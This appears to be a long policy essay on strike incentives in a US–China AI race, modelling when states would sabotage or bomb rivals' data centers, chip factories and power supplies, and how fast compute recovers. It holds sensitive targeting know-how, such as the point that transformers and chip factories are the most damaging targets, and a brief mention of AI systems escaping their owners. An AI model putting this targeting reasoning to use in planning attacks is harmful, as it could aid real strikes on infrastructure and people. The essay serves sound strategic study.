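
### Copying the weights

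A government that fears losing a trained model can copy it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. An unfinished model takes longer because engineers must also save the intermediate quantities that the training method uses. With a common method, the total is about 14 terabytes, which takes about three hours to transfer on the same connection.

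The owner of a model can copy it months before any crisis for the price of a few drives, whereas a second missile has to be built in a factory and costs about as much as the first. A second missile also gives the enemy one more weapon to fear, but a second copy of a model does the rival no harm. If anything, the copy makes an attack less rewarding, which reduces the pressure on both sides.

Copying the weights weakens security because each additional copy is another that a spy can steal. The owner could publish the weights so that bombing could never destroy them, but this would also give them to the rival. Most states in a race would prefer to keep a few guarded copies, which is enough to preserve the weights if the attacker doesn't know where all of the copies are.

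The larger limit is that a copy needs chips to run on. Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips split equally among four sites, with the weights stored at each, and an attack destroys three of the sites. The surviving model is as capable as before, but with 25,000 chips it can do only a quarter of the work. A training run with three months left would need about a year if it slowed in proportion. Otherwise it would have to wait for replacement chips and buildings, which can take longer than a crisis lasts.

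A state could also run copies at a number of existing data centers, including some abroad. The Modern War Institute article counts more than ten thousand data centers worldwide, and operators are converting many conventional sites to hold a mix of ordinary processors and AI chips. American and Chinese companies are both building in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. But access to a foreign site depends on the host country. Vogt and Kollars suggest that in a regional war Beijing might press Malaysia to deny American firms access to their computers, and Washington could presumably try the same with Chinese firms.

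A state that has copied its weights and spread its chips has protected its present AI capability about as well as it can. But it can't, in half an hour, copy a model that it hasn't finished training.

### Rushing to finish

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure in AI will therefore most likely take the form of haste. A government that expects an attack on its main training site can try to finish the model before the attack, without deciding to go to war. Laboratory managers can shorten some tests and skip some reviews, and each of these steps looks small and is hard to see from outside.

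A rough calculation shows why the threat of attack could tempt a project to skip safety tests. Suppose the project needs six more months, the last two for safety testing, and each month there is a 5 percent chance that an attack will end it. It has a 74 percent chance of reaching the end with the tests and an 81 percent chance without them. Suppose also that the tests reduce the chance of a serious accident after release from 10 percent to 2 percent. The chance of finishing the model and avoiding an accident is then 72 percent with the tests and 73 percent without them. If there were no threat of attack, the figures would be 98 and 90 percent. Skipping the tests gives the better odds once the monthly risk of attack passes about 4 percent.

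These figures treat an accident as no worse than losing the project, which favors skipping the tests. Suppose instead that success has a value of 100, interruption 0, and an accident −20. Testing is then slightly better again at a 5 percent monthly risk of interruption. At 10 percent a month, however, an accident would have to be worse than about −127 for testing to be the better choice. A leader who believes that an attack is close, and that other people would bear the harm from an accident, will cut the tests.

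Iraq's nuclear program is an example of haste under threat. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to make a single bomb with uranium from reactor fuel that international inspectors were monitoring. It had previously left this material alone for fear of discovery, but now planned to finish the bomb within months. Coalition bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

Rushing to finish training makes sense only if the finished model is safer from attack than the unfinished one. It often would be, since its owner can spread copies among smaller sites. The finished model might also help with the defense, or its completion might persuade the rival that it is too late to attack. But if the model can run only in the building where it was trained, finishing early gains the owner very little, because the attacker can still destroy the building. Good backups also reduce the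 incentive to rush, because a laboratory that saves its progress at a distant site with enough chips to continue can lose its main site and still finish, though later.

Speeding up can also provoke the attack the owner fears. Under MAIM, signs of sudden acceleration would give a rival a reason to sabotage the project sooner. The owner, expecting this, would hurry more. Root (2026) models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In these games, mutual sabotage can be an equilibrium, meaning neither side does better by stopping alone, and the possibility of preemption makes the competition fiercer.

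This effect is hard to separate from the haste that competition already causes. A RAND newsletter describes a study that treats the race to AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may push ahead as fast as it can because slowing down could give the other a decisive advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard an all-out race driven by such expectations as a serious danger to the United States. Both describe a fear of coming second, which would tempt laboratories to cut corners even if every data center were invulnerable. A threat of attack adds a deadline that may come before the rival is expected to finish.

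The threat could also slow a project down. Moving chips to scattered sites, screening staff and checking code for tampering all take time, and a government that wants to avoid being attacked may visibly hold back. How these effects balance is an unsettled empirical question. RAND has begun to explore it with a game called Breakwater, introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The game is meant partly to find out how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks players will accept.

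If the laboratories do rush, the likely result is an accident with a poorly tested model. That could do serious harm, including to the rival, but a first strike is a different danger and calls for different remedies. Better backups and a lower risk of attack would reduce the incentive to skip tests. So would making the laboratories answerable for safety to someone other than the official who wants the model finished.

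### Trading the program away

A government can also use a threatened program to bargain for concessions, and it does lose that option if a rival destroys the program. In June 1994 the United States was considering an attack on North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. By October the two governments had signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze the complex in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bomb material. The agreement broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

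The threat of attack makes a bargain of this kind easier in one respect. Suppose a state values its finished AI project at 100 and puts the chance that a rival will destroy it first at 40 percent. The project is then worth 60 to the state, or less if it counts the damage from the attack itself. It should accept any offer above that, although it would have wanted 100 without the threat. The rival has a reason to make such an offer because sabotage might fail or start a war. Fear of losing the project therefore pushes the state to settle quickly, whereas fear of losing exposed bombers pushes a state to attack before they are destroyed.

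Copying protects a model from bombs, but it also makes it nearly impossible for an owner who agrees to give the model up to prove that no copy remains. A rival can count large data centers from satellites and could send inspectors to check how their chips are being used, so a workable agreement would probably limit compute and leave existing weights alone. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes something broader than a single trade, in which both powers rely on mutual restraint, assurances and more resilient systems instead of threats of preventive war. The assurances would have to cover attacks on the rival's data centers as well as the pace of research, because a state that still expects an attack has little reason to slow down.

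### Defending the site with other forces

Finally, a government can use its armed forces to protect a data center. Waiting doesn't make air defenses less valuable, because they are meant to be fired when an attack comes. Most American and Chinese data centers are also inside their owners' borders, and Vogt and Kollars think this protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. An attacker would have to bomb the territory of a nuclear power, which could threaten to retaliate with forces unrelated to AI.

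In some places the owner may worry more about capture. The Modern War Institute article points to the AI data centers being built in southern Taiwan, which an invading Chinese army might try to seize intact. The defenders could destroy the chips to deny them to China, much as a retreating army blows up bridges. They would lose little by doing this if the site was about to fall anyway, and they could wait until the enemy was near, so having this option gives them no reason to start a war.

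The dangerous way to defend a data center is to destroy the enemy's missiles and aircraft before they take off. This is a first strike, and the opportunity may pass because launchers disperse in a crisis. But the temptation to strike arises because the launchers are exposed, as with bombers on a runway. Even a state with very exposed data centers would gain nothing by attacking launchers it could not find.

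## What a first strike gains when the targets are not the weapons

Destroying a missile on its launcher gives the attacker some protection, because the enemy can no longer fire it. A data center is usually not a weapon, so destroying one does not usually provide that protection. If the trailing power bombed its rival's three largest AI sites, the rival would immediately lose much of its compute. It would still have its submarines, aircraft and cyber units, and its government would have a strong reason to use them.

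The rival could strike the attacker's data centers in return or hit something the attacker values more. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts that Iran's drone strikes on three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026 were a response to the American campaign Operation Epic Fury. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Iran was able to retaliate while under much heavier attack than a raid on a few data centers, and a country that had lost only data centers would still have its whole arsenal.

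An attack on data centers therefore lacks the main benefit of striking first in the bomber example, where 40 of the 60 points gained came from catching enemy aircraft on the ground. However, destroying a data center does weaken the enemy's retaliation if its AI systems help the enemy fight.

### Adding the cost of falling behind

In the bomber case, a government did better to strike first once it put the probability of an enemy attack, *p*, above *a*/*b*. That rule assumes that peace costs nothing. In an AI race peace can be costly, because the rival may use it to pull ahead. Let *R* be what a state loses if there is no war and its rival overtakes it. A state that waits then loses *b* with probability *p* and *R* with probability 1 − *p*, so it does better to strike when

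*a* < (1 − *p*)*R* + *pb*

Here *a* and *b* cover everything that follows from a war, including any lead the rival still has afterwards. Setting *R* to zero gives the original rule.

If neither side's attack would damage the other's weapons, a war should do the state about the same harm whoever starts it. With *a* equal to *b*, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*a* < (1 − *p*)*R*, which reduces to *a* < *R* unless an attack is certain. The probability of attack then no longer affects the decision, and the state should strike only if war would harm it less than falling behind.

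If *a* and *b* are both 90 and *R* is 30, a government that sees an even chance of attack expects to lose 60 by waiting, and one that sees a 90 percent chance expects to lose 84. Either would lose 90 by striking, so both should wait. If *R* is 95, the expected loss from waiting is 95 when there is no chance of attack and 90.5 when the chance is 90 percent. Striking is now better at every probability below certainty. Its advantage shrinks as the chance of attack rises, because the government would lose less by being attacked than by waiting and not being attacked.

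A state in the second position has a preventive motive, and making its own data centers safer would not remove it.

The rule also changes which mistakes are dangerous. With equal costs, a false report of incoming missiles gives a government no reason to launch, since it can wait and reply just as well. A false report about a rival's laboratory is more dangerous because it raises *R*. Suppose a decisive AI breakthrough by the rival would cost the state 100 and an ordinary lead would cost it 20. If the state puts the chance of a decisive breakthrough at *q*, then *R* is 20 + 80*q*, and a war costing 90 makes sense only when *q* is above 87.5 percent. Leaders would need to be very sure of their intelligence. If they expected the war to cost only 50, the threshold would fall to 37.5 percent.

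### When going first does cost less

The preemptive motive returns if striking first reduces the damage from retaliation. Suppose a state loses 90 points in a war, 20 of them from retaliation, and striking first would halve the loss from retaliation. Then *a* is 80 and *b* is still 90. With *R* at 30, the state should strike when 80 is less than 30 + 60*p*, which is true when *p* is above 83 percent.

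That is a high threshold, but it falls quickly as the state becomes more afraid of falling behind:

| Cost of falling behind (*R*) | Strike if *a* = *b* = 90? | Strike if *a* = 80 and *b* = 90? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Above 89% |
| 30 | No | Above 83% |
| 60 | No | Above 67% |
| 75 | No | Above 33% |
| 95 | Yes | Yes |

(The second column holds for any probability of attack below certainty.)

At *R* = 75, a state that would otherwise never strike will do so on a one-in-three suspicion of attack if going first gives it a ten-point advantage. The preemptive and preventive motives are distinct, but they add together, so a government that fears its rival's next model has less to lose by acting on a doubtful warning.

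If one state can reach the other's territory more easily, *a* and *b* are still equal, because the advantage reduces that state's losses from war whoever starts it. The United States, for example, has long-range bombers and bases in Japan and Guam, while China has no comparable bases near the American mainland. If *a* and *b* both fall from 90 to 40, *p* still drops out, but the state will now fight if falling behind would mean a loss of more than 40. One-sided reach therefore makes preventive attack more tempting without creating any hurry to preempt. Israel was in roughly this position in 1981, because Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little about the bombing of its reactor.

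Strong missile defenses give a state more reason to strike first only if it attacks the enemy's weapons rather than just its data centers. Suppose the enemy has 200 missiles and the state can shoot down 80. If the state bombs data centers, the enemy can still fire all 200 missiles and 120 get through, the same number as if the enemy had fired first. If the state instead destroys half the missiles, the enemy can fire only 100 and 20 get through. Cold War strategists worried that missile defense would encourage first strikes because defenses that can't stop a full attack can still stop most of a weakened one.

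Sabotage is harder to fit into the rule because the victim may not know who did it. Suppose an attacker loses 5 by mounting a covert cyberattack and another 90 if the victim identifies the attacker and responds with war. If *R*, the loss from falling behind, is 30 and the sabotage is sure to work, the attacker does better by striking as long as the chance of being identified is below about 28 percent. If the sabotage works only half the time, the attacker still expects to lose 15 from falling behind, so the chance of being identified must be below about 11 percent. In a race between two powers, secrecy may not last anyway, since each will suspect the other first. That suspicion may also be wrong, so a Russian operation against an American laboratory could lead the United States to retaliate against China.

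Cheap, deniable sabotage is therefore the most plausible kind of attack on AI, but it is still preventive. After an attacker ruins a rival's training run, the rival's hackers can still ruin the attacker's, unless they depend on the sabotaged machines.

The last doubt is that a government whose data centers have been bombed might not dare to order a reply that could lead to nuclear war. An attacker who counts on this will expect a lower *a*. Suppose the attacker's 90-point loss consists of 25 points from trading attacks on data centers and 65 from a 13 percent chance that the exchange grows into a nuclear war, which would be a loss of 500. Without the nuclear risk, the attacker would lose 25 points by striking, less than the 30 it loses by falling behind, so striking would be better. But a nuclear risk of just over one percent is enough to make waiting better again.

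Schelling called this kind of danger a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threat works if the attacker thinks events could plausibly get out of hand. The victim doesn't have to promise nuclear retaliation, which few would believe in answer to a raid on computers.

Striking first may also leave a country worse off than being struck. The victim decides how to reply and can keep the reply mild, but the attacker has no such control. Allies may desert a country that fires first, as Golda Meir feared in 1973. If *a* is 95, *b* is 90 and *R* is 30, even a government certain of being attacked should wait.

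### What leaders would have to believe

The main uncertainty, then, is the size of *R*. Burdette and Demelash approached it through the study of preventive war. Their framework sets out variables that shape the pressure to attack, and they applied it to three AGI scenarios. In a 1987 *World Politics* article, "Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War", the political scientist Jack Levy related the preventive motive to how far a state expects to decline, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how good its chances are if it fights now. The size of the decline and the risk of a later war determine *R*, and the chances of winning now affect *a*.

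Burdette and Demelash tie the odds of attack to what leaders believe about AGI in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of their paper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). He sees a trap in this for people who advise governments. Telling officials how much AI could change the world might prepare them for it, but it might also convince them that they can't let a rival get there first. That belief could make an attack more likely whether or not it is correct.

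Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The state without AGI has more to fear, but the extended rule suggests why the state with AGI may be more willing to fight. It may be able to use AGI to defend itself or weaken its rival's forces, which lowers *a*. The trailing state would have to fight against that advantage. It also has to act on a forecast, whereas the leading state has seen what its own system can do.

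According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is. Both can be true for different kinds of attack. In the example above, a government that gives a decisive breakthrough a 50 percent chance has an *R* of 60, which is too low to justify a war costing 90 but high enough to justify covert sabotage costing 40.

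Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give three good reasons to think *R* is lower than the most alarming forecasts imply. AI might improve gradually enough that no country gets far ahead. A state that falls behind might steal the leader's model. And nuclear powers could probably harden their forces enough to retaliate credibly without leading in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja object that we can infer little from a gap of a few months, because a country that fully automated its AI research could leap ahead in that time.

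Theft deserves more attention in this argument, because the extended rule compares only war with waiting. Let *R* be 95, and suppose that trying to steal the rival's model adds a loss of 5 and has a 60 percent chance of reducing *R* to 30. The expected loss is then 61, compared with 90 for war. A state with too few chips to run the stolen model would gain less, but even a desperate government has other options to try before bombing.

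In 1963 and 1964, before China's first nuclear test, American officials seriously discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities. The facilities were not yet weapons, so China could not use them to retaliate. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the following month. The test showed that American targeting information was poor. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium.

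The United States made that choice when China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas today each side would be choosing whether to attack a nuclear-armed country. But American officials in 1964 could compare the Chinese program with their own vastly larger nuclear arsenal. No one has comparable experience with superintelligence, and leaders who expect it to make nuclear weapons useless may not find the precedent reassuring.

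### Whether the threat to strike is credible

MAIM requires more than a state that would like to stop its rival's AI project. The rival has to believe that the state will try, and has to prefer stopping to being sabotaged. Wildeford and Delaney doubt both. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks them or may lack them:

| What makes deterrence work | Nuclear attack | Sabotage of AI projects |
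|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | The launch of a nuclear weapon | AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously calls for a response |
| A visible threat | Missiles can be seen coming | Projects may be hidden, and outsiders may misjudge what a model can do |
| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to punish | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| A reply that survives | Very likely | Unclear |
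| A reply that works | Very likely | Cyberattacks may fail, and owners can rebuild or move their work |
| Weapons that stay under control | Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape its owners |
| Shared understanding | Each side knows all this about the other | Governments do not yet think in terms of MAIM |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these comparisons are misplaced because MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on identifying the saboteur. The sabotage comes before any attack by the rival, and a laboratory that expects sabotage can be deterred without knowing who will carry it out.

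They are right about how their proposal is meant to work, but in their reply they concede that if sabotage comes first, the victim decides whether to retaliate and still has its weapons. Wildeford and Delaney raise this problem, noting that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China could risk nuclear war even if it never fired a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings by American generals as evidence that a threat can work without a precise red line, but those warnings would also make China hesitate to sabotage an American data center.

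Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger answer on red lines. They propose acting when a rival begins an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Even if they are right, a foreign government would have to distinguish full automation from the heavy use of AI already common in laboratories' research, and the two may look much the same from outside.

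A more practical objection is that there are too many targets. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, that the threat is not credible. Mazarr later restated the argument, saying that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the data centers used for the most advanced AI are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

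Both sides may be right, because they have different aims in mind. Setting back a whole country's AI industry might require hundreds of strikes, while stopping one training run might require only one. Modern War Institute's *Data center warfare* considers a future in which much of a country's economic activity depends on a few dozen giant campuses, which would mean far fewer targets. The number of strikes is probably not the hardest part anyway, since American and Israeli forces hit thousands of targets in Iran in a few days, though Iran had weaker air defenses than China and no nuclear weapons. An intelligence recursion could be harder to stop than a training run, since many copies of a model would do much of the work, and the owner can divide them among sites.

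The decision depends on how much of the loss from falling behind an attack would prevent. If *R* is 95 and the rival overtakes the attacker anyway half the time, the attack prevents an average loss of 47.5 points. A war that causes the attacker a greater loss than this is not worth starting, even for a state that considers falling behind almost as bad as losing everything. How many months a strike gains is a separate question, but *R* can't be settled without answering it.

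Rehman and colleagues also argued that a credible threat of sabotage might still fail to deter, because a state that halts its AI program loses much the same thing as a state whose program is sabotaged. Suppose a project is worth 100 to its owner and sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping it. Continuing to race is then worth 40 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the owner should race. By contrast, a country that refrains from a nuclear attack keeps its cities and gives up very little.

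Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still steer the rival toward safer methods. In the example, this works if the rival has a safer alternative. Suppose it can run a slower program, without an intelligence recursion, that is worth 50 and that no one will sabotage. It should then choose that program. But the saboteur has to leave the program alone even if it is succeeding, and a state that fears falling behind will find this difficult.

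Mazarr's deeper complaint is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM bases stability on the possibility of striking first. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories and prone to misread them. He also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block any later attack. Leaders who believe this have a deadline, and waiting for better intelligence could mean losing the chance to act.

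Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They accept that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their models. This seems right, and it makes the credibility dispute less reassuring than it first appears. Even if a government's threat is too weak to deter the leading power, that government might still attack out of desperation after deterrence had failed.

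### The proposal that Washington consider strikes

Stokes's 2026 report for CNAS considers the same decision for a United States that has lost, or is about to lose, its lead to a surprise Chinese breakthrough. It divides the path to AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. A preventive strike before China reached AGI could come in any of the first three phases, including the third if the United States were the state that had AGI. Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single, observable moment. An American president might then have to decide on a strike without knowing which phase the country was in.

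The report treats bombing as the last resort. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, it describes cyber sabotage as less likely to provoke large-scale retaliation and attacks with missiles and bombs as carrying the greatest risk of escalation. It also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first, and find better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. On the numbers used here, those recommendations make more sense than a strike, because theft lowers *R* and tracking makes a mistaken estimate of *R* less likely.

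Stokes's account of what AGI would do also weakens the case for bombing. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. The state would still have to apply the technology to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. If so, the loss from letting China reach AGI first might be closer to 30 than to 95, and a war between nuclear powers would be far worse than that loss. A strike could still look worthwhile if American leaders became convinced that a Chinese system would quickly give China the ability to disarm them, but they would have to base that judgment on the kind of intelligence that Stokes expects to be unclear.

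The Chinese reaction shows how the proposal might affect the other side's estimate of *p*. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, presents the report as an advance look at possible American policy because the report's author once worked in the White House and CNAS has close ties to government. The editorial calls the idea a "preemptive strike", although an attack meant to keep China from acquiring AGI would be preventive. It also reminds readers that both countries have nuclear weapons and says what this means "needs no elaboration".

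If Chinese leaders took the proposal seriously, they would have reason to expect an attack on their data centers. But they would not gain much by bombing American data centers first, because the bombers and missiles that threatened their own would still be there.

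## How much time the loss of computing power costs

Firing an exposed missile before an attack uses its full value, but a data center delivers its value over years. A busy site already runs day and night, so its owner can't work it harder in the last week of peace to get the next year's computing done early. If an enemy destroys the site, the owner loses the computing it would have done before a replacement starts up, plus the price of the replacement.

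Suppose a site cost $10 billion to build and does computing worth $400 million a month. If the owner needs 18 months to replace it, the loss is $7.2 billion of missed work plus $10 billion for rebuilding. If spare machines elsewhere take over after one month, the missed work is $400 million. The speed of replacement therefore matters more than how the owner uses the site before the attack.

In an AI race, a government mainly wants to know how long losing computing power will delay it, so money is a poor measure of the loss. The delay can be much shorter than the time it takes to rebuild the destroyed sites, because the country keeps opening new ones in the meantime.

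### Two paths back from the same strike

Suppose a country's installed compute triples every year and a strike destroys 90 percent of it. If the level before the strike is 1, the strike leaves the country with 0.1. Without the strike, it would have had 3 after one year and 9 after two.

In the first case, the strike leaves chip factories untouched and new chips arrive on schedule. The country stays 0.9 below its original path, so its level after *t* years is 3^*t* − 0.9. It regains its old level when 3^*t* reaches 1.9, which takes about 7 months. After one year it has 2.1 instead of 3. It would have reached 2.1 about 4 months earlier without the strike. After two years it has 8.1 instead of 9, and the lag shrinks to about 1 month.

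The lag shrinks because most of the compute the country will have two years after the attack did not exist when the attack happened. The figures slightly understate the damage because they leave out the work the destroyed chips would have done. Over the two years, the country does about a quarter less computing than it had planned.

In the second case, growth depends on how much compute survived. The country still triples its compute every year, but from a base of 0.1, so its level is 0.1 × 3^*t*. It needs ln 10 / ln 3 years, or about 25 months, to return to its original level. However long it keeps growing, it stays 25 months behind the path it would have followed without the loss.

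The first case is more likely if the owner has already paid for the chips, the factories are out of the attacker's reach, and powered buildings are ready. The second case is more likely if AI companies pay for new chips with what they earn from the old ones, or if investors lend in proportion to what a company already has. The second case could also apply to a country that relied on its own AI systems to design chips and run factories.

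Real recoveries would probably fall somewhere between the two:

| After the strike | Old level returns after | Lag one year later | Lag two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries continue as planned | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Deliveries continue at half the planned rate | 11 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| Deliveries stop for a year, then return to plan | 15 months | 37 months | 4 months |
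| Growth depends on what survived | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |

The third row could describe a blockade that ends, or a year in which nobody will pay for new sites. This case is the worst after one year but nearly harmless after two, provided the factories can deliver everything originally planned for the second year.

An outside estimate gives a rough check on the last row. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. The country in the last row has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and its 25-month lag is slightly above that range. The example counts only chips, but developers also find methods that get more out of each chip. If better methods triple what a chip can achieve each year, the two kinds of progress together multiply capability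 by nine a year. A tenfold loss of compute then sets the country back ln 10 / ln 9 years, or just under 13 months.

### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model posted on an online forum in 2026, with a longer paper and public code, gives a more detailed estimate of how long an attacker could keep the United States or China from training an AI model of a given size. Size is measured in effective compute, which is the number of calculations adjusted for better methods. A method that achieves the same performance with half the calculations doubles effective compute without any new chips. The sizes correspond to two milestones set by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and superintelligence.

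The strike model has three main inputs. The first is Romeo Dean's forecast of world compute. The second is data from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, on how much of each country's compute sits in its largest sites. Epoch has little data on China, so the author used separate estimates that gave China about 14 percent of world compute, then lowered this to 9 percent by the date of the strike, expecting Chinese firms to find it harder to import, smuggle or rent advanced chips. The third is the AI Futures Project's account of software progress, in which progress depends on compute because researchers need chips for experiments and, increasingly, for AI systems that help design and run those experiments.

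The author then varied the attack. The smallest version is a single strike on a country's largest data centers that destroys 50 to 90 percent of its present compute. This barely delays either milestone, because each year brings more new compute than the last as factories make more and better chips. The lag shrinks in the first row of the table for the same reason.

Destroying chip factories instead causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Only a handful of plants make the most advanced chips or do the specialized packaging that joins them to their memory. The author estimates that destroying these plants would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if the companies that make the plants' equipment were unharmed.

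The delay from losing computing power depends heavily on how close a project is to its goal. Suppose again that chips and methods each triple every year, and that an attack on factories stops all chip deliveries for two years but leaves data centers running. A project that was two years from its goal will finish a year late, while one that was a month away will finish only a month late, because nearly all the chips it needs are already installed and better methods can make up for the rest. An attacker therefore gains most by striking factories early, when it has the least evidence that the rival's AI will ever be dangerous. A government that waits for convincing evidence will have to attack the data centers instead, because striking the factories will no longer cause much delay.

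The middle version of the attack hits both installed chips and the factories that make new ones. Hitting both does not raise the peak delay much, but factory strikes remain useful for longer, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones.

In the most extreme version, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and then 90 percent of what it adds each month. In the simple example, this moves the country from the first row of the table to the last, because it always has a tenth of the compute it planned to have. If the attacker has also destroyed the factories, few chips reach the data centers, and the attacker soon destroys most of those. This would be more like a long war than a first strike, because the attacker would have to keep bombing new sites in another nuclear power's territory for years.

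The estimated delay is roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no version produced a delay of more than three years. A single strike on data centers alone would probably cause a delay well below the one-to-five-year range, because its effect is much smaller than that of a strike on factories.

These numbers are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them. The three-year ceiling in particular depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that better methods soon make up for missing chips. The ceiling is too low if research needs more large experiments than the AI Futures Project expects, and too high if methods improve faster than expected.

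### Putting the surviving chips in one laboratory

A government can respond to a strike by taking over the remaining compute and giving it to its leading AI company. In the strike model, that company receives 90 percent of the surviving compute and of any added later, and uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and factories.

Little of a country's compute goes into its leading company's research in peacetime, which helps explain this result. Suppose the leading company has 20 percent of national compute. Under the strike model's assumptions, serving customers initially takes up 37 percent of that share, which leaves 12.6 percent of the national total for research. If an attack then destroys 80 percent of the country's compute and the government gives the company 90 percent of the rest, the company has 18 percent of the original total,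 all for research, or 43 percent more than it used for research before the attack. On these figures, an attacker would have to destroy more than 86 percent of the country's compute to leave the company with less for research than it started with.

An attack that only slows the supply of new chips could therefore speed up the project it was meant to stop. In an example given with the strike model, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens Washington into concentrating its compute, and the leading American laboratory could then have more chips than if China had done nothing.

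The offset would probably be smaller in practice. The chips that survive a strike on the largest data centers would mostly be in smaller ones. These chips are hard to combine for a large training run and better suited to experiments and to running many copies of an existing model as research assistants. The government would also have to cut off banks, hospitals and its own agencies from AI services just after an attack, and the American armed forces would presumably insist on keeping the compute they use for targeting and logistics. The tested scenario, a 90 percent transfer in the same month as the strike, therefore looks like the upper limit.

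The government could also concentrate its compute without being attacked. If it was about to do this anyway, the strike only brought the decision forward, and the attacker should not count the extra research compute as a drawback of striking.

### Whether the money and the electricity would be there

The strike model's results apply to a country that decides to keep racing and spends whatever it takes to stay on its original schedule. Its author acknowledges that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for new data centers after an enemy had bombed the old ones. A government might pay instead if it considered the sites important enough to defend, but they would require hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a government at war would have other uses for that money.

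If funding fell by half and deliveries fell with it, the country's lag would be about 9 months after two years and would never fall below about 7½ months (second row of the table). Most improvements in the attacker's aim would change the lag by less than this. With deliveries on schedule, even a strike that destroyed every chip in the country would leave a lag of only about 1.3 months after two years.

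Replacing the buildings is probably not the slowest part of the recovery. The AI company xAI says it brought its first 100,000 chips in Memphis into operation in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building and temporary gas turbines. Few wartime projects would go that smoothly, but a government could save time by waiving planning rules and commandeering warehouses.

Electricity is a harder problem. Limited power supply is now the biggest constraint on building data centers in the United States, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. It estimates that 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. In December 2025 PJM, the grid operator that serves Virginia and Pennsylvania, failed for the first time to secure enough committed power for the years ahead, falling about 6.6 gigawatts short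 of the reserve it needed. Texas is the only major data center region forecast to have enough energy to meet demand through 2030.

These shortages slow the growth that would otherwise make up for the loss. If a country's compute only doubles each year, it needs 11 months to regain its old level instead of 7, and it is still more than 4 months behind after two years. The shortages also leave little room for new chips or chips rescued from damaged sites, since only about 1 percent of data center space is available, according to the American Security Project.

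On the other hand, a bombed data center may still have its grid connection, which its owner would find hardest to replace. If the attack destroys the computer halls but leaves the substation and power lines intact, the owner can install new chips at the same site without joining the queue for a new connection. The grid operator PJM aims to review new power projects in one to two years, not including construction.

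A strike on a campus's power supply could stop it for longer than a strike on its chips, at least while chip factories are still delivering. An attacker who understands this will aim at the transformers. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order and have few spare slots, so buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. A utility could move transformers from less important sites, and the owner could run gas turbines on site, but turbines have waiting lists too. A strike on the power supply would leave the chips unharmed, so the owner could use them elsewhere if it found the power.

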